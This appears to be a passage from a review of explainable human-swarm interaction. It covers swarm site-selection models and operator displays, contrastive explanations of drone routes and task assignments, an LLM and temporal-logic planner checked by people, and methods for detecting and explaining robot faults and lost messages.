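A rough calculation shows why the original model needed correcting. If one site is worth 0.7 at 150 metres and another is worth 1.0 at 350 metres, a drone can make seven trips to the near site in the time it takes to make three to the far one, ignoring time spent in the base. With equal numbers of supporters, the near site gets 7 × 0.7 = 4.9 units of advertising and the far site gets only 3 × 1.0 = 3. The corrected model makes supporters of the far site advertise 350/150 times as often, which raises its total to 7. The far site then leads by 7 to 4.9, the same ratio as the sites' values, 1.0 to 0.7.

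The operator could use three commands. "Investigate" made ten undecided drones support a chosen site, "abandon" made the swarm ignore a site, and "decide" committed the swarm to a site if at least 30% of the drones already supported it. Twenty-eight people used all three models. The table gives the share of decisions in which a swarm chose the best site.

| Model | Easy, no operator | Difficult, no operator | Easy, with operator | Difficult, with operator | Minutes per decision, with operator |
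|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 7% | 95% | 56% | 3.0 |
| Corrected | 77% | 64% | 94% | 81% | 4.0 |
| Operator-led | – | – | 96% | 88% | 5.3 |

In difficult decisions, the swarm in the original model quickly agreed on a poor nearby site without good evidence, even after some drones had found the best one. Telling an operator that most of the swarm supports the site would be accurate, but it could make a bad choice look sound. A better explanation would be that the site is close to the base, so drones that support it return and advertise it more often.

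The display did not give operators this reason, but it did show each site's estimated value, so they could notice when a swarm favoured a poor site. They often responded by abandoning a site that already had at least 10% support. Each operator did this an average of 4.8 times with the original model and 2.2 times with the corrected one. With the original model, 44% of difficult decisions were still wrong, although operators who issued more commands tended to succeed more often. Cody and colleagues suggest adding arrows from the base to the favoured sites, which might make the preference for nearby sites visible.

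Operators' sense of how well they understood a swarm was a poor guide to how well they could predict its behavior. All 28 ranked the operator-led model as the easiest to understand, but they answered 77% of forecasting questions correctly with it, compared with 79% for the original model and 90% for the corrected one. They always used the operator-led model last, so practice should have helped them. It required about twice as many commands per minute, and the researchers suggest that the extra commands may have left operators too busy to think ahead.

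### One symbol per drone or one per swarm

Roundtree and colleagues compared two displays using the same task. The individual display showed all 800 drones on a map, coloured by state. The group display replaced each swarm with a rectangle divided into four parts, one each for drones that were undecided, favoured a site, had committed to one or were moving there. A part grew brighter as more drones entered that state. Each site had a green area for its value and a blue area for its support. In both displays, operators could open windows with exact numbers.

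The analysis covered 56 people. Twenty-eight people at Oregon State University used the individual display, and the 28 Vanderbilt University participants from Cody and colleagues' experiment used the group display. With the corrected model, swarms chose the best site in 75% of decisions under the individual display and 88% under the group display. Decisions took an average of 4.3 and 4.0 minutes, respectively.

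Without an operator, swarms using the corrected model chose the best site about 74% of the time. Operators with the individual display therefore barely improved accuracy, although they shortened each decision by about half a minute. Watching every drone may not have helped them see where the swarm was wrong.

In a second analysis of the same participants, Roundtree and colleagues compared two of the decision models under both displays. During the task, the operators answered questions that tested the three levels of situation awareness.

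| Display | Model | Perception | Understanding | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Corrected | 59% | 72% | 65% |
| Individual | Operator-led | 80% | 65% | 52% |
| Group | Corrected | 92% | 88% | 90% |
| Group | Operator-led | 94% | 91% | 77% |

The group display scored higher in every column. With either display, forecasts were about 13 points more accurate under the corrected model, but the difference was statistically significant only for the group display. Designers should therefore test a display with the decision rule the swarm will use.

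Part of the gap between the displays may have come from practice. People with the individual display always began with the corrected model, while about half of those with the group display had already completed a trial with the original model. The two groups also came from different universities and used different equipment. But the individual-display group scored slightly higher on a test of spatial reasoning and rated themselves better at video games, so weaker spatial or gaming skills don't explain its results.

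The questions were a limited test of whether operators understood the reasons for a swarm's behavior. One "understanding" question was "Which Collective has achieved a majority support for Target 7?", where a collective is one of the four swarms. A person could answer it by reading numbers from the screen, without knowing why the drones preferred that site. The forecasting question "Will support for Target 1 decrease?" comes closer to the problem of the shrinking majority, but a correct yes or no doesn't show that the operator knew the reason.

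The group display also had weaknesses. Operators reported that it was more mentally demanding. When they told a swarm to abandon a site, it was the best site 44% of the time, compared with 32% with the individual display, although this difference could be chance. Some operators repeated an "abandon" command that had already taken effect. Roundtree and colleagues suspect these operators were confused because an abandoned site could still show some support. It could do so because a few drones sometimes got lost when their base moved, and they kept visiting the site because commands reached drones only inside the base.

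Roundtree and colleagues recommend showing zero support as soon as the operator abandons a site, because operators expect it. This would probably prevent repeated commands, but it would reduce soundness by hiding drones still visiting the site. A label such as "abandoned; three drones have not received the order" would remove the confusion without hiding those drones.

### Progress bars and the effects of commands

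Bhagat Smith, Baskaran and Adams (2024) redesigned the group display in a follow-up, *Improving Transparency in Human-Collective Visualizations*. A yellow bar in each swarm's symbol showed how many drones favoured the leading site, with a dotted line at the 50% threshold where drones began to commit. An orange bar then showed progress towards moving. A large red X covered abandoned sites.

Twenty-five people each used two versions, Simple and Informed. When an operator prepared a command, the Simple version showed whether its effect would be good, neutral or bad. The Informed version used arrows to show how the command would change support for the leading site and the chance of choosing the best one, and it had a blue bar for that chance.

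| Measure | Earlier group display | Simple | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best site chosen | 88% | 89% | 90% |
| Minutes per decision | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Best site's share of abandoned sites | 44% | 7% | 13% |
| Clicks on sites to open or close number windows, per person | 82 | 13 | 11 |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 90% | 64% | 64% |

The earlier display was tested in the previous experiment, where the tasks were different. In the new experiment, swarms always had at least four sites to choose from, while in the earlier one the number of available sites could shrink as swarms occupied them. The questions were also harder. For example, a yes-or-no question about whether a swarm was likely to choose a site became a question about which swarm could choose the best site faster. The fall from 90% to 64% therefore doesn't show that the redesign made people less aware, and similar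 accuracy on a harder task is mildly encouraging.

With the new displays, the best site made up a smaller share of the sites that operators abandoned, which Bhagat Smith and colleagues treat as a sign of better understanding. But operators also abandoned far more sites, about one per decision compared with roughly one in every ten decisions with the earlier display. Multiplying the averages gives a crude estimate that they abandoned the best site about 0.04 times per decision with the earlier display, 0.07 with Simple and 0.17 with Informed. The share may therefore have fallen because operators abandoned many more poor sites, not because they made fewer serious mistakes.

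The comparison between Simple and Informed is fairer because the same people used both. The extra predictions in Informed made no significant difference to overall accuracy or awareness. The researchers suggest that its arrows may have been confusing, and that the predictions may have been inaccurate, since they came from a simple rule applied to the swarm's current state. Both versions used such a rule, but support in a swarm also depends on how drones influence each other later.

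The yellow bar also leaves out the runner-up. If 45% of drones favour one site and 40% favour a better one, the bar makes the first site look close to winning, even if its support is about to fall.

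## Explaining routes and task assignments

Once the drones in a swarm have agreed on a destination, they have to fly there and divide the work among groups. The experts whom Naiseh and colleagues surveyed asked about both. One asked, "Why did the swarm follow this route, not another one?" Another asked why one cluster (a group of robots within the swarm) was better than another at a certain task, and a third asked what would happen if a cluster did a different task.

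A computer can answer all of these questions in the same way, by working out what would happen under the alternative and comparing the result with the actual plan. In an example from *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026), a vehicle would have needed more time without road A, so the explanation for taking road A is that it saved time. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that such comparisons are simpler than a full causal analysis. According to *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a contrastive question narrows down the possible reasons. For example, if both routes avoid the same radio mast, the mast doesn't belong in the explanation.

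### Two clusters and two tasks

Suppose two clusters of drones have to search two streets, one street each. The table shows how many minutes each cluster would need.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Cluster 2 | 6 | 5 |

The planner puts cluster 1 on task 1 and cluster 2 on task 2, for a total of 4 + 5 = 9 minutes of flying time. Swapping them would take 7 + 6 = 13 minutes. If the operator asks why cluster 1 is on task 1, or what would happen if the clusters swapped, a good explanation is "Swapping the clusters would take 13 minutes of flying time instead of 9." If both clusters start together, the last search ends after 5 minutes under the plan and after 7 under the swap. An operator looking for survivors may care more about these finishing times than about the totals, so the explanation should say whether it compares total flying time or finishing time.

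Operators need to see the total time for both tasks, because the best plan sometimes gives a task to the slower cluster. Saying only that cluster 1 is faster at task 1 would be shorter, and it is true here, but the same reasoning can fail elsewhere. Suppose cluster 1 needed 4 minutes for task 1 and 3 for task 2, while cluster 2 needed 6 and 8. Keeping cluster 1 on task 1 would take a total of 12 minutes, while swapping the clusters would take 9, so the best plan would give task 1 to cluster 2 even though cluster 1 is faster at it.

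Schneider, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *CE-MRS*, automated this kind of comparison for teams of robots with different abilities. The user asks why a certain robot is not on a certain task, and the software then takes these steps:

1. It puts the robot on that task and has the planner produce a new schedule and new routes.
2. It checks whether the new plan is possible. If the robot lacks a necessary ability, the tasks would happen in the wrong order or no safe route exists, the explanation gives that reason.
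3. If the plan is possible, the software compares how long the whole mission, each task and each robot's work would take.
4. It drops the small differences. In the researchers' version, a difference has to exceed a tenth to count.
5. It puts the remaining differences into a sentence template, along with relevant facts such as the robots' speeds.

In the example with two clusters, the swap would lengthen task 1 by 50% and task 2 by 40%, so both differences would appear.

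Schneider and colleagues' software explains plans that may be based on incorrect information. If someone has entered the wrong speed for a robot, for example, an explanation that mentions an implausibly long flight could expose the mistake. In a study, 22 people each judged six plans for a search-and-rescue mission, and the explanations significantly improved their ability to find and fix errors. This is a more useful measure than whether people liked the explanations. However, the software is for reviewing a plan before the robots set off, when the operator has time to try several alternatives.

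### Three ways to explain a route

Brandao and colleagues built three simple programs to give the experts in their study something concrete to criticise. Each program explains why a robot takes path Y instead of path Z.

Two of the programs use a planning method called conflict-based search. *Conflict-Based Search for Explainable Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian, 2022) describes how it works. The planner first finds the shortest path for each robot, ignoring the others. If two robots would then be in the same place at the same time, the planner tries two alternatives, one that bars the first robot from that place at that time and one that bars the second. It finds a new path for the barred robot in each case and repeats the process until it has a plan without collisions.

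Suppose the preferred routes of drones A and B both pass through a narrow gap between two buildings. In the chosen plan, A flies around the buildings in 14 seconds and B goes through the gap in 10, for a total of 24. The operator asks why A does not use the gap.

**Forcing the alternative.** The first program makes the planner solve the problem again with A going through the gap. A now needs only 10 seconds, but B has to wait and needs 16, so the total is 26. The program explains that sending A through the gap would increase the total time. If the totals were equal, it would explain that the planner had chosen between the two plans by chance.

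**Changing the priority.** The second program multiplies A's time by a weight, where a higher weight means higher priority, and searches for the lowest weight at which A would get the gap. With a weight of w, the weighted total is 14w + 10 for the chosen plan and 10w + 16 for the alternative, and the plan with the lower total is better. The chosen plan is better at w = 1 (24 against 26), but the alternative is better at w = 2 (36 against 38). The program repeatedly halves the range between a weight that is too low and one that is high enough, and approaches 1.5, where both totals are 31. The explanation is that A would use the gap if its priority were above 1.5. This helps an operator who knows that A is carrying urgent medical supplies and can raise its priority.

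This method does not always produce an answer. In the example with two clusters, the swap makes both clusters slower, so no weight on either cluster would make the swap the better plan.

**Changing the map.** The third program looks for places on the map that would have to be blocked or clear for the path the operator expected to be the best one. Suppose a single drone flies along the east side of a block when the operator expected it to take the west side. The explanation might be that the west side would be best only if a certain point on the east side were blocked. After a hurricane, the operator may know that a building has collapsed at exactly that point, and so learn from the explanation that the planner's map is wrong. Brandao and colleagues' program works only when the robot's path does not interfere with other robots' paths, so it could not explain the routes of drones A and B.

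Several experts criticised the sample explanations for focusing on one robot and ignoring the effects on others. "The total would be higher" leaves out the useful part, which is that drone B would have to wait. A better explanation would be "If A used the gap, B would arrive 6 seconds later, and A would save only 4."

A more serious difficulty is that the first program assumes the planner has found the best plan. Most planners in real use look only for a reasonably good one, because a warehouse may have thousands of robots and need new plans constantly. When the program forces the alternative, the resulting plan may therefore be better than the chosen one. The correct explanation is then that the planner missed this better plan, and a developer has to look at the planner's settings or shortcuts to find out why. The experts expected most explanations of real planners to be of this kind, which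 is harder to compute.

Several explanations can also be true at once. Drone A goes around the buildings because the gap is narrow, because both drones have equal priority and because the planner minimises total time. The best one to give depends partly on what the person asking can change. An operator may be able to change a priority, a warehouse designer could widen a corridor, and a developer could have the planner minimise something else.

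### Showing that routes do not collide

An operator who has to approve a plan may care less about why the drones take their routes than about whether they will collide. A picture of all the routes may not show this, because two routes can cross safely if the drones reach the crossing at different times. A video shows the timing, but the operator would have to watch it very slowly to check every pair of drones.

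*Explainable Multi Agent Path Finding* (Almagor and Lahijanian, 2020) proposes dividing the plan into segments of time and drawing one picture for each. Within a segment, no two routes share a square of the map. People notice crossing lines almost at once, so an operator can check each picture at a glance. If no lines cross in any picture, the plan has no collisions.

A simple procedure finds the smallest number of pictures for a given plan. The computer follows all the routes together from the start and begins a new segment whenever a robot is about to enter a square that another robot has already used in the current one. For example, if drone A passes through a square at step 3 and drone B reaches it at step 5, the first picture covers steps 1 to 4 and the second begins at step 5. Ending a segment early never lets later segments reach further into the plan, so no other division needs fewer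 pictures. In one of the paper's examples, three robots cross a 10 × 10 grid in 23 steps, and three pictures are enough.

The segments can also make a plan safer to carry out. No two drones use the same square within a segment, so if every drone finishes one segment before any starts the next, a late drone can't hit another.

Finding a plan that needs only a few pictures is much harder. This is NP-complete even for two robots, and the number of possibilities Almagor and Lahijanian's program had to search grew exponentially with the size of the map. Plans that are easy to check can also take longer to carry out. Suppose five drones have to pass through a corridor 20 squares long. If they follow each other closely, they need about 25 steps but also about 25 pictures, because each drone keeps entering squares that the one ahead has just left. Going one at a time requires only five pictures,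 but about 100 steps.

Using fewer pictures usually lengthened plans less in tests on standard maps. In one case, cutting the number of pictures from three to two lengthened the plan from 57 steps to 61. The worst case was a map with many rooms, where going from two pictures to one lengthened a plan for three robots from 46 steps to 76. The shortest plans never needed more than four pictures, but these results cover at most eight robots and leave out runs the program could not finish.

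Kottinger and colleagues made the search faster by adapting conflict-based search to treat a plan that needs too many pictures as another conflict to resolve. Their fastest version took about as long as the ordinary method and produced plans with far fewer segments, but it can fail to find a plan even when one exists. *MAPS-X* (2020) extends the idea from grids to robots that move continuously.

A flat picture works less well for drones, because two routes can cross on the operator's map even when one drone flies safely above the other. Almagor and Lahijanian suggest dividing the airspace into layers or choosing, for each segment, a viewing angle from which no routes cross. They left how to find such angles to later research.

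### When no computer holds the plan

All of these methods rely on a planner with information about the whole group. *Temporal segmentation in multi agent path finding with applications to explainability* (Almagor, Kottinger and Lahijanian, 2024) describes its planning algorithms as centralised, meaning that they run on one processor with full knowledge of all the robots. These include the adapted conflict-based search, which the researchers' 2022 paper had called decentralised because it plans each robot's path separately.

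A swarm without central control may have no plan to compare with the alternative. Suppose the drones of cluster 1 took task 1 because they were the first to receive a call for help. Swapping tasks with the other cluster might still take 13 minutes instead of 9. That would justify the assignment, but it would not be the reason for it, because no drone compared the two total times. An operator who mistook it for the reason might expect the clusters to swap whenever that would save time. The explanation "Cluster 1 received the call first" would better help the operator predict what the drones will do next time.

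Some decentralised swarms are designed to minimise a total across the whole swarm, even though no drone has the whole plan. The simulated drones in *Demonstrating Performance Benefits of Human-Swarm Teaming*, for example, divide up their targets to keep total energy use low. A comparison of energy use would be a fair explanation of their choices, as long as some computer could collect the figures.

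A central computer could also explain task assignments by simulating how the members of a group might have bargained over them. *Why didn't you allocate this task to them?* (Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2020) describes such a system for teams of people. The computer has information about how burdensome each task is for each person. In the simulated negotiation, people take turns proposing an allocation, and the others accept or reject it. If someone objects to the result and suggests an alternative, the computer uses part of the negotiation to show why the alternative would fail, revealing as little as possible about how burdensome the tasks are for other people. Most participants in the studies considered the allocations fair, and those who questioned them found the explanations understandable and convincing.

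The same method could produce convincing but false explanations of a swarm. The people in these studies had not negotiated, and the system did not present the negotiation as real. Robots in a swarm do exchange messages, so an operator could easily mistake a simulated negotiation for a record of a real one. The explanation would be faithful only if the robots had bargained by the same rules and the simulation used their actual costs.

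### Simulating the alternative

Experts in Brandao and colleagues' study suggested running many simulations under different conditions to find out what causes a behaviour. This could work for a swarm because a simulation needs only each robot's rule and a starting situation. To answer "What if the clusters swapped?", a computer would start from the drones' last known positions and battery levels, then run the rules with and without the swap.

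The swap has to represent an action the operator could take, such as sending an order to each cluster. Otherwise the simulated drones may follow their normal rules and return to their old tasks. If they return even after receiving the order, the operator should learn that too, because the order alone would not be enough.

Chance is one source of error. Suppose the two arrangements take 9 and 13 minutes on average, but each total varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. If the totals are normally distributed, comparing one run of each would wrongly make the swap look better about 8% of the time. With 20 runs of each, the averages would almost certainly be in the right order.

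More runs can't correct a mistake in the simulator. Some mistakes don't change which arrangement looks better. If every simulated drone flies 10% too fast, for example, both totals shrink by the same proportion. But if the simulator's map lacks a field of debris that adds 5 minutes to cluster 1's work on task 1, the real total for the original arrangement is 14 minutes. The swap would then be better, yet every batch of simulations would still put the original ahead.

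The operator's computer can partly check for this by comparing the simulation of the original arrangement with the real flight. If cluster 1 finished after 4 minutes in the simulation but is still searching after 8 in the real flight, the comparison with the swap is probably unreliable too. A good match would be reassuring, but it would not prove that the simulation of the alternative is accurate, since the drones have not flown those routes.

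### A language model with rules people can check

*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets operators check and edit plans for large numbers of robots. The paper calls the robots a swarm, but a central server assigns tasks to groups of them, and software on an operator's tablet assigns work within each group. This is a form of central planning, so the methods described above could in principle explain the system's choices.

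The work passes through several stages:

1. **Perception.** Software finds objects in the robots' camera images and labels them as tasks, such as a fire, or as resources, such as water.
2. **Ordering the tasks.** Experts write the mission's rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen over time. Software turns the rules into an automaton, a diagram of the stages a mission can be in and the steps that lead from one to another. A search through the automaton then gives each group its tasks in a permitted order.
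3. **Breaking tasks into steps.** A language model retrieves a similar case from a library of emergency plans and proposes one or more sequences of steps, which the operator can confirm or change.
4. **Assigning the steps.** An optimisation program chooses a sequence and gives its steps to robots with the right abilities.

One of the rules, slightly shortened, is

□(trapped → ◇(inspect ∧ ◇rescue))

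The square means "always" and the diamond means "eventually", so whenever someone is trapped, an inspection must eventually take place, and a rescue must eventually follow. The automaton can guarantee that the plan obeys this rule, but "eventually" sets no deadline, so a rescue an hour later would satisfy it. The guarantee also depends on whether the experts wrote the right rules.

In simulations of a chemical plant with 40 robots, the system completed 96% of its tasks, compared with 76% for the best of the other systems. Eighteen volunteers, three with relevant professional experience, planned both with the system and by hand. The average quality score of their plans rose from 7.9 by hand to 9.0 with the system. Non-experts' planning time fell from 101 seconds to 48, and the average number of interactions fell from 3.49 to 0.79.

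The reported effect on operators is less clear. The paper's abstract gives a 49% reduction in "physiological stress", but the results section attributes that figure to a questionnaire about workload and reports an 11.2% fall in stress, based on measurements that included heart rate and skin response. Both figures are relative to planning by hand, so the benefit may have come from having a computer do most of the work, and neither figure shows that people understood the plans better.

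When the researchers removed human checking, the plan-quality score fell from 9.8 to 5.9 and the average number of completed tasks fell from 97.6 to 57.4. In one case, an operator corrected a label that identified disinfectant as a fire extinguisher, which allowed a rescue to go ahead.

The system explains some aspects of its plans. The automaton display shows which tasks are complete, whether the robots have followed the rules so far and whether they can still finish the mission. The rules explain why a rescue comes before a fire. Chen and colleagues report that people could predict the rest of a plan from part of it with nearly 98% success. This is the closest they come to testing understanding, but a person can recognise a familiar sequence without knowing the reasons for it.

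But the paper doesn't describe a way for the system to answer "Why this robot and not that one?" In one example, the system sent a four-legged robot to fetch water and a tracked vehicle to inspect the site. An operator swapped their roles, which made the work more efficient. The paper doesn't describe the system explaining the original assignment or forecasting the swap's effect beforehand. The system mainly turns people's goals and instructions into plans they can check.

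Contrastive explanations should be fairly easy to add, because the software already calculates some of the necessary figures. In one task, a drone found a closer source of water. The assignment program calculated that using it would cut the time from 40 seconds to 23, and redirected a vehicle. The display could give the operator those two times as the reason for the change.

Such explanations would still depend on good radio links. Chen and colleagues assume perfect, continuous communication between the server, the tablets and the robots, which is unlikely in a disaster. They suggest that robots could exchange data at meetings planned in advance. Between meetings, the operator would be looking at an old plan, and any explanation based on it could be out of date.

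## Explaining faults, lost messages and outdated data

Motors wear out, cameras fail and radio messages go missing, and any of these can make a swarm stop or miss a casualty. The operator needs to know which drone has the problem, what the problem is, and whether to recall the drone, restore a radio link or leave the swarm alone.

### Why a partly failed robot can be worse than a dead one

Researchers often assume that swarms cope with broken robots automatically, because there are many robots and no single one is essential. Bjerknes and Winfield (2013) tested this in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, using ten small wheeled robots that moved as a group towards an infrared beacon. A robot could detect whether the beacon's light reached it, but not where the light came from. Robots in the light kept slightly farther from their neighbours than robots in the shade,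 and any robot that had gone 2.5 seconds without having to avoid another turned back towards the centre of the group. Together, these rules moved the swarm to the beacon.

The researchers then disabled some robots. A dead robot lost all its functions, while one with failed motors could not move but still sensed and signalled. The table shows how long the rest of the swarm took to get clear.

| Failure | Average time to get clear |
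|---|---|
| None (estimate for a failed robot that does not slow the others) | 328 seconds |
| One dead robot | 387 seconds |
| Two dead robots | 453 seconds |
| One robot with failed motors | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with failed motors | 1,279 seconds; only six of ten runs reached the beacon |

Robots drive around a completely dead robot as they would any other obstacle. But if only its motors fail, it still sends out the infrared signal that its neighbours use to find the centre of the group, so they keep turning back towards it. Bjerknes and Winfield describe this as anchoring the swarm. Healthy robots sometimes stayed behind with the stuck ones.

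Adding robots makes the problem worse in their model, because a larger swarm is wider and slower. If each robot works for eight hours on average before it fails, a swarm of ten has a failure every 48 minutes and takes about 15 minutes to get clear of the failed robot. A swarm of 40 has a failure every 12 minutes and takes about 59 minutes, long enough for four or five more robots to fail. In the model, a swarm of 40 has only about a 50% chance of continuing to work. This estimate is pessimistic because it treats every failure as a motor failure and extrapolates from experiments with ten robots.

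A group display can easily hide the fact that a swarm is anchored. A count of robots in radio contact falls from ten to nine when a robot fails completely, but stays at ten when only its motors fail. Average speed may fall by only a tenth, because the nine working robots are still moving around the stuck one. The speed of the group's centre would show that the swarm has almost stopped making progress, but not which robot is responsible.

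Some partial failures do less harm. *Swarm Performance Indicators* (2023) proposes comparing a swarm that contains faulty robots with a smaller swarm of healthy ones. Suppose ten healthy drones search 100 hectares an hour, so nine would search about 90. If one drone develops a fault and the ten search 95 hectares, the faulty drone is still helping. If they search only 60, it is slowing the others down, and the operator should remove it if possible. An explanation that includes this comparison is more useful than one that only warns that a drone is faulty.

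### From a reading to a diagnosis

To explain a fault, a computer has to detect that something is wrong, identify the robot and work out which part has failed. *A Data-Driven Method for Metric Extraction to Detect Faults in Robot Swarms*, by Lee, Milner and Hauert (2022), presents a method for finding measurements that a robot can make on board and that differ clearly between faulty and normal robots. The researchers tested it on a simulated warehouse swarm that fetches and delivers boxes.

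*Towards Fault Mitigation in a Robot Swarm Using Neuroevolution* (Lee and Hauert, 2023) gives scores for how well 15 measurements separate faulty robots from normal ones. A score of 1 means complete separation, and a score near 0 means hardly any. The table shows four of the 15. "State" records whether the robot is searching for a box or carrying one.

| Fault | Speed | Deliveries | State | Objects in range |
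|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot move | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Moves at 10% of full speed | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| Moves at half speed | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Cannot lift boxes | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Cannot put boxes down | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Side cameras have failed | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.91 |

Each row is a signature that a program can translate into words. If a robot moves normally but delivers nothing, its speed rules out a motor failure. A robot that can't lift boxes is always searching, while one that can't put them down is always carrying. The program could then tell the operator, "Robot 4 has carried the same box for ten minutes and cannot put it down."

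The half-speed fault has almost no signature, with a best score of 0.19 on any of the 15 measurements. This may matter little in practice, because every response Lee and Hauert tried for half-speed robots, including removing them, made the swarm deliver fewer boxes. An operator who notices a slow robot in this warehouse may do best to leave it alone.

Faults that develop slowly are harder to detect because there is no sudden change to notice. O'Keeffe (2024), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms*, proposes a method for them based on the immune system. Each robot stores five-second recordings of its speed, turning and power use, and gives each recording a score that changes at the rate

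(match with own recent behaviour) × (1 + k₁ × best match with known faults) − k₂ × (sum of matches with other robots' recent behaviour) − k₃

where k₁, k₂ and k₃ are constants that the designer sets. The score rises if the robot keeps repeating a pattern that the others don't show, and rises faster if the pattern resembles a known fault. A score above 1 counts as a fault. If every drone slows down in a strong wind, their patterns match and the scores stay low. If only drone 7 slows down while drawing more power, its score climbs.

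The library of known faults also provides the diagnosis. O'Keeffe assumes that a technician or a diagnostic test finds the true cause of each fault during repair and labels the recording with it. When a similar pattern appears later, the program reports the label of the closest match. In a test with ten simulated robots, the program correctly identified in 87% of cases whether the left motor, the right motor or both had worn out.

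That figure excludes false alarms, which an operator could not filter out. Of all the program's diagnoses, 79% were correct, 12% named the wrong motor and 9% were for robots with no fault. Many real faults had no close match in the library, so the program could not tell which motor was worn. In those cases it should report "motor fault, side unknown" instead of guessing.

An early warning gives the operator more options. O'Keeffe (2025), in *Anticipating Degradation*, compared two responses to wear in simulated robots: sending them back to base for repair while they could still move, and shutting them down where they were. Sending them back gave similar or better results in almost all cases tested. Robots that were shut down sometimes blocked corridors the others needed. A good message would therefore include a deadline, such as "Drone 7's left motor is wearing out. Recall it within ten minutes."

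### Judging neighbours or monitoring the group

A robot with a dead battery or a crashed computer can't report its own fault, but its neighbours may detect it. Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis (2017), in *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms*, had 20 simulated robots watch each other while they worked. Each robot described its neighbours' behaviour with six yes-or-no features, such as whether a neighbour had moved or had another robot within 15 cm for most of the past ten seconds. Software modelled on immune cells learned which combinations of features were normal. The robots then voted on whether each neighbour was behaving normally, and the swarm reached a verdict only after more than five votes.

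The table shows the percentage of time that this method and O'Keeffe's detected a fault in one robot. The tests differed in many ways, so the comparison is only rough.

| Method | Fault | Time detected |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours vote (Tarapore and colleagues) | Stuck wheels, or obstacle sensors with high or random readings | 89% |
| Neighbours vote | Obstacle sensors that never report an obstacle | 55% |
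| Neighbours vote | Large errors in locating other robots | 32% |
| Robot compares itself with others (O'Keeffe) | Worn motors | 64–78% without a library of faults, 79–86% with one |
| Robot compares itself with others | Worn signal transmitter | 79–85% without a library, 84–100% with one |

The rates in the voting test were low partly because some faults made no visible difference. Some tasks did not use the broken sensor. In others, healthy neighbours moved out of the way of a robot that couldn't detect obstacles. The swarm did detect this fault when the robot got stuck against a wall, out of range of the group. An operator may want to know about the fault before then, because neighbours can't help the robot once it is separated from them. Tarapore and colleagues suggest that robots should check themselves as well as each other.

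The swarm correctly treated robots with no fault as normal 97–99% of the time. If the rates were the same for 100 drones, one of them faulty, the swarm would wrongly flag about two healthy drones at any given moment, and only about one flag in three would be correct. Some of the healthy robots flagged in the simulations really were behaving unusually, such as those that took a minute or two to find the flock. "Drone 12 is behaving differently from its neighbours" would be a sounder message than "Drone 12 is faulty", unless a diagnosis supports the stronger claim.

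All these rates come from simulations. In *Fault Detection in a Swarm of Physical Robots*, Tarapore, Timmis and Christensen (2019) report that seven real robots using the voting approach could reliably detect hardware faults in each other, even when the swarm changed its behaviour. Judging a neighbour's movement may be harder outdoors. To work out how fast a neighbour is moving, a robot has to subtract its own motion, and Shefi and colleagues warn that robots' estimates of their own motion are prone to error.

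A computer can also monitor the swarm from outside. KAUST's *One bad apple can spoil a robot swarm*, from a Saudi university, describes a method that learns how measurements of a healthy swarm normally vary together and looks for departures from that pattern. To catch small changes, it uses running averages instead of judging each reading separately. A typical running average is

new average = 0.1 × latest reading + 0.9 × old average

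Suppose a measurement normally varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a worn motor raises its mean to 1. An alarm triggered by any single reading above 3 would take 44 readings on average to go off. The running average varies much less, so its alarm limit can be about 0.7, which it would typically cross after about 12 readings. According to KAUST, the method detected sudden faults, gradual drifts and complete stops significantly better than existing approaches. KAUST also says the method does not depend on data sent by the robots.

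Group averages and comparisons between robots can miss different faults. A group average becomes less sensitive to a single fault as the swarm grows. One stopped drone lowers the average speed of 20 drones by 5%, but that of 100 drones by only 1%. Its neighbours can notice it equally well in either swarm. But robots that treat the majority as normal can miss a fault that affects most of them. When six or more of O'Keeffe's ten robots were wearing out, false alarms increased because the healthy robots had become the unusual ones. A group average would show the widespread decline but not its cause.

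Methods that judge normal behaviour by some other standard may avoid this. In Millard's (2016) thesis, robots simulate what their neighbours should be doing and compare this with what they see. *A Distributed Approach for Fault Detection in Swarms of Robots* (Carminati, Azzalini and colleagues, 2024) uses machine-learning classifiers and reports good performance whatever the share of faulty robots. It would make sense to combine the approaches for an operator, using group measurements to show that the swarm is doing badly and neighbours' reports to find the drone responsible.

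### A broken drone or a broken link

A drone that stops reporting may have crashed, but it may also be behind a building or have a broken radio. One simple check is to have every robot signal regularly that it is working. *Predictive Fault Tolerance for Autonomous Robot Swarms* (2023) mentions a version inspired by fireflies, and Tarapore and colleagues note that researchers had demonstrated it on real robots only for complete failures. A robot whose motors alone had failed would keep signalling unless it noticed the fault itself. In Bjerknes and Winfield's experiment, the check would find the robots that had failed completely but could miss those with only motor failure, which did more harm.

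Intermittent faults are even more confusing, because a link may work again by the time anyone tests it. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) describes a method that prepares backup routes for messages in advance. The robots collect one batch of data through the usual route and another through a backup, then test statistically whether the two batches differ. If they do, the robots can switch routes, and a timer stops them from switching back and forth too quickly. An operator could then see the message "the data from drone 3 were corrupted on the way" instead of "drone 3 has a faulty sensor". The method assumes that the backup data are free of faults, and it sends data to a leader robot, which many swarms do not have.

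Messages that pass through several drones are especially likely to go missing. If a report has to cross five links that each work 90% of the time, 59% of reports arrive. At 70%, only 17% arrive, so a drone that reports every ten seconds gets through about once a minute. The drones with the oldest data on the operator's screen are therefore often in the most difficult places, where something is most likely to have gone wrong.

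### When an explanation is out of date

The operator's picture of the swarm combines reports of different ages, so an explanation based on it may describe a situation that no longer exists. Such an explanation is not sound, even if it was once true. One expert in the survey by Naiseh and colleagues said that limited bandwidth, swarm size and environmental conditions make it hard to produce sound and complete explanations. Another suggested that a casualty might have moved since the swarm's records were last updated.

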